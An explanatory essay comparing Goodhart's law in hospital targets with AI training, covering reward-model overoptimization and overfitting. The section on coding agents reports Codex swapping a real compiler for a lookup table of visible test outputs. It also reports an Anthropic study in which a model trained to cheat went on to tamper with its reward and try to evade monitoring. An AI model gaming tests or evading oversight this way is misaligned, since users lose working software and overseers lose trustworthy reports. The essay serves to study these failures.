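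Economists then tried to find out by comparing England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but didn't punish managers for long waits. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) measured the change in England against the change in Scotland, so that trends common to both would cancel out. They estimated that the targets cut the number of people waiting more than six months for planned hospital treatment by about 20 percent, and the number waiting more than a year by about 60 percent. Their data couldn't show whether other care had suffered.

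The same four economists studied that question in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008). They found that the targets reduced the average wait by 13 days and the longest waits by much more. Hospitals treated more planned cases, with no apparent cut in emergency care. There was no sign that managers had reordered the lists to treat the patients closest to the limit first. Quality of care didn't fall, and on some measures it rose. Managers did manipulate the lists by suspending or removing patients, but on the available measures this didn't harm patients' health.

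This is good evidence that the shorter waits for planned treatment were real. It doesn't refute what Bevan and Hood found, because managers can game a target while also making progress toward it, and 25 people at one hospital could easily go unnoticed in a national average. Overall, the waiting lists resemble the hiring example, in which the measure became less trustworthy while the thing it measured improved, but pursuing the target did serious harm at the eye clinic.

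The ambulance evidence is harder to interpret. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that all four countries of the United Kingdom had the eight-minute target, but only England publicly shamed services that missed it. England met the target, while the other three countries missed it by wide margins. The shaming evidently had some effect, but because a third of English services corrected their response times, the comparison can't show how much sooner ambulances arrived.

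Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets because the alternatives also had problems. They proposed auditing the data properly and making the checks less predictable. For example, drivers may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on.

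## How far does the comparison with AI training hold?

AI training is a good parallel for an organization that pursues a poor measure, but a weaker one for an organization that has removed its slack. In both AI and management, a score can keep rising after the results people want have begun to fall. But AI developers can often detect this with data held out of training and can sometimes fix it with a bigger model, while a clinic or a person can rarely do either.

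The comparison comes from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, not from Parrish and Beaubien. His *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (2022) applies the idea of overfitting, a common fault in trained models, to schools, markets and governments. Dan Shipper's essay for Every, *The Optimal Level of Optimization* (2023), mainly summarizes that argument in plain language, but also applies it to personal goals, such as finding a partner or designing a workout.

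### How overfitting happens

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers little by little so that the formula makes smaller errors on a set of examples. Suppose the clinic's owner trains a model to predict how many patients will come in each day, using 300 days from last year and holding back the other 65. The goal is a small error on future days, and the error on the 300 training days is a proxy for it.

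Early in training, the model learns recurring patterns, such as busy Mondays. Its average error might fall from 12 patients a day to 5 on the training days and 6 on the days held back from training. After that, the model has mostly chance events left to learn. One Thursday in March was busy because a bus broke down outside, and the model can lower its training error by predicting a crowd on days that look like that Thursday. After much more training, the error might be 1 patient on the training days but 9 on the days held back. The model now fits last year's chance events so closely that it predicts new days worse than before.

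### The strong version of Goodhart's law

Sohl-Dickstein generalizes this into what he calls the strong version of Goodhart's law. If people optimize a measure effectively, "the thing it is designed to measure will grow worse", and may end up much worse than if they had done nothing. For example, schools that focus on standardized tests may neglect the skills the tests are meant to measure, and researchers who get a cash bonus for each published paper may publish incorrect or trivial ones. He calls such examples "possibly facile" and gives no measurements for them.

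This is too strong as a general law. In the hiring example, a larger pool of candidates always got the clinic a better doctor. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. For errors that are independent of the goal, the online post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* advises optimizing as hard as you like if huge errors are very rare, and holding back if they aren't.

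*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error in the score are independent. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more, selecting harder for high scores keeps improving the goal even when the two are correlated. In another example, huge errors are fairly common and tend to accompany low values of the goal, so selecting for ever higher scores drives the goal to its minimum. A clinic that ranked doctors by patient ratings could have this problem if a few doctors got enormous ratings by prescribing whatever patients asked for.

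Sohl-Dickstein also suggests how the standard remedies for overfitting might carry over to society:

| Remedy | In machine learning | One of Sohl-Dickstein's social versions |
|---|---|---|
| Better proxy | Collect training examples closer to the cases the model will face | Change laws and incentives so that they reward the goal more directly |
| Penalties | Penalize large parameters | Charge a small fee for every email |
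| Noise | Add random variation to the inputs or parameters | Give school tests at unannounced times |
| Early stopping | Stop when the error on held-back data starts to rise | Suspend trading when stock prices become too volatile |
| Less capacity | Use a smaller model | Limit lobbying groups to ten people |
| More capacity | Use a much larger model | Invest in basic research on clean energy |

Some of these remedies carry over easily. Bevan and Hood's proposal to make checks on hospitals less predictable is a way of adding noise. Early stopping, which Sohl-Dickstein considers the most effective protection against catastrophic overfitting, carries over less well. It works in machine learning because the developer has a second measure that shows when to stop. His other social versions of early stopping include short deadlines for proposals and a ban on election coverage in the last 48 hours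 before a vote. These limit effort, but nobody is measuring whether further effort has started to do harm, so the limit could come too early or too late.

### Over-optimized reward models

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein mentions a paper that uses the word "overoptimization" for the same effect. That paper studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a proxy for human judgment that predicts which answer a person would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to earn higher predicted rewards.

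In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) asked how hard developers can optimize against such a proxy. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and used the labels to train and test proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They could then optimize against a proxy and measure how the gold reward changed.

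They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, much as the clinic's owner hired the top scorer from a pool of candidates. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely. Moderate optimization can be very useful. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, picking the best of four answers significantly increased human preference for the answers of WebGPT, a model that browses the web.

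Gao and colleagues measured optimization pressure by how far the chosen answers had moved from those of the starting model. Their measure, the KL divergence, takes each answer the optimized model gives, asks how many times likelier that answer has become, and averages the logarithm of this ratio. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under best-of-n sampling follows the curve

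$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where the starting model's reward counts as zero. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the harm builds up. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the reward peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$, then falls back to zero at $d = 10$. Any further optimization leaves the answers worse than those of the starting model.

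These values only show the shape of the curve, since reaching $d = 5$ by best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion answers. If $\beta$ were 0.25, the peak would be at $d = 2$, or about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$.

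Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so developers could optimize against them harder and get better results. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher reward and gained less from optimization, but it reached its peak at about the same distance as a smaller one.

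Developers often subtract a penalty, called a KL penalty, from the reward as the language model moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy's score at a given distance without measurably improving the gold reward. It affected the gold reward much as stopping early did, so two of Sohl-Dickstein's remedies had similar effects. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

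They also considered why the gold reward fell at all. Random error, like the luck in the hiring example, can't explain the fall, because quality would still keep rising with the score. They attribute it mostly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores long after the extra length has stopped helping.

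Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't fix over-optimization and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, re-examined how much data a reward model needs. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 answers. This peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000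 comparisons would raise the peak by only about 40 percent. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxies almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. They have not yet tested the result with human preferences.

### Coding agents that game their tests

A clear recent example of over-optimization comes from coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise software with little human help. People can't read all the code these agents produce, so they rely on automated tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a data-reading tool of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, but the researchers withheld other tests that combined those features in ways the written instructions required. They used the gap between the two pass rates to measure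 reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the user wanted.

Every model did very well on the visible tests, but the hidden tests showed large differences. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps. More rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

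In one run, OpenAI's agent Codex had to build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can execute. It first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It later ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The new version looked up answers in this table instead of compiling the programs. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept it because its visible score was higher.

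That run is over-optimization in the full sense, because the search replaced a partly working compiler with a useless one. Most of the gaps Zhao and colleagues found are weaker evidence of it. Deliberate cheating was rare, and agents more often built features that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. A gap like this shows that the visible score was misleading, but not that further optimization made the program worse.

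Cheating in training can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers at Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew it could cheat in. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, although they found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. Bevan and Hood had worried that gaming would spread from one hospital manager to another, whereas here it spread from one kind of task to others within a single model.

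### What a clinic can't copy

Developers can easily hold data back, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing a finished system against held-out human judgments because a high reward-model score isn't enough. They can also save copies of a model during training and return to an earlier one if the results get worse. A clinic can't run the same year twice under different rules, and a person choosing a career has even less to compare. If the clinic's experienced doctor leaves because of the ten-minute visits, canceling the policy won't necessarily bring the doctor back.

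Organizations can sometimes find a substitute. The patient survey that cast doubt on English hospitals' reported emergency waiting times was a useful check because the target relied on the hospitals' own records. If managers' jobs came to depend on the survey, they would have a reason to game it too.

AI developers similarly have to choose whether to turn their hidden tests into training targets. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task it grew by 25 points. They suggest that more tests help when an agent has the ability but lacks the right feedback, and can backfire when the task is too hard for it.

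The analogy also suggests a single peak, after which more optimization only does harm. Machine learning has a well-known exception called double descent. As a model gets bigger or trains for longer, its error on new data may fall, rise, and then fall again. Sohl-Dickstein illustrates the effect of size by fitting curves to ten data points. With 4 parameters, the curve is smooth and passes near the points but can't hit them all. With 10, it can just hit them all, but only by swinging wildly elsewhere. With 10,000, it hits every point and stays smooth in between.

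Organizations don't necessarily work this way. The ten-parameter model fails because it has barely enough freedom to fit its data, and nothing similar explains why the clinic's doctor shortens visits. Sohl-Dickstein himself thinks it would be a terrible idea to try to fix institutions by making them better at pursuing the wrong goals. But double descent does show that a decline in results doesn't prove a system has passed its best possible point.

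### Is over-optimization in AI a kind of fragility?

Overfitting overlaps with the fragility in Farnam Street's Efficiency entry but isn't the same, though Shipper makes them sound alike by writing that over-optimized algorithms can't handle variations or new challenges well. The overfitted model of patient arrivals does badly even if next year is just like last year. A model that isn't overfitted could predict all 65 held-back days well and still fail in a flu epidemic, because those days came from a year without one.

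Reward hacking is closer to the clinic that paid its doctor per visit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes it as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model, meaning a poor stand-in for what people want. Codex had enough time and computing power when it replaced its compiler with a table, and more slack would only have given it more time to work on the visible tests. Sohl-Dickstein lists "reducing slack in supply chains" among the efficiencies that his law might apply to, but he doesn't explain how a shortage of stock resembles a bad proxy.

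The falling reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments partly reflects both problems. The reward model works well on ordinary answers and badly on unusual ones, which is a kind of fragility. But the optimization itself produces the unusual answers, whereas the forest's climate changed for outside reasons.

A closer parallel to fragility comes from pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model, or train it further for a particular use, such as following instructions. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared saved versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) was better before fine-tuning than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning to follow instructions,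 it was more than 2 percent worse on several standard tests.

To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to their parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it. This resembles the carefully designed forest, where a single tree planted in a firebreak could let a fire through. The longer-trained model really was better until its parameters were changed, so the proxy wasn't at fault in the usual way.

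The loss in OLMo-1B was small, though, and the researchers didn't see it in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In the small models, the harm appeared after less pre-training when the changes made afterward were larger, so the point at which extra pre-training stopped helping depended on how much someone was going to change the model.
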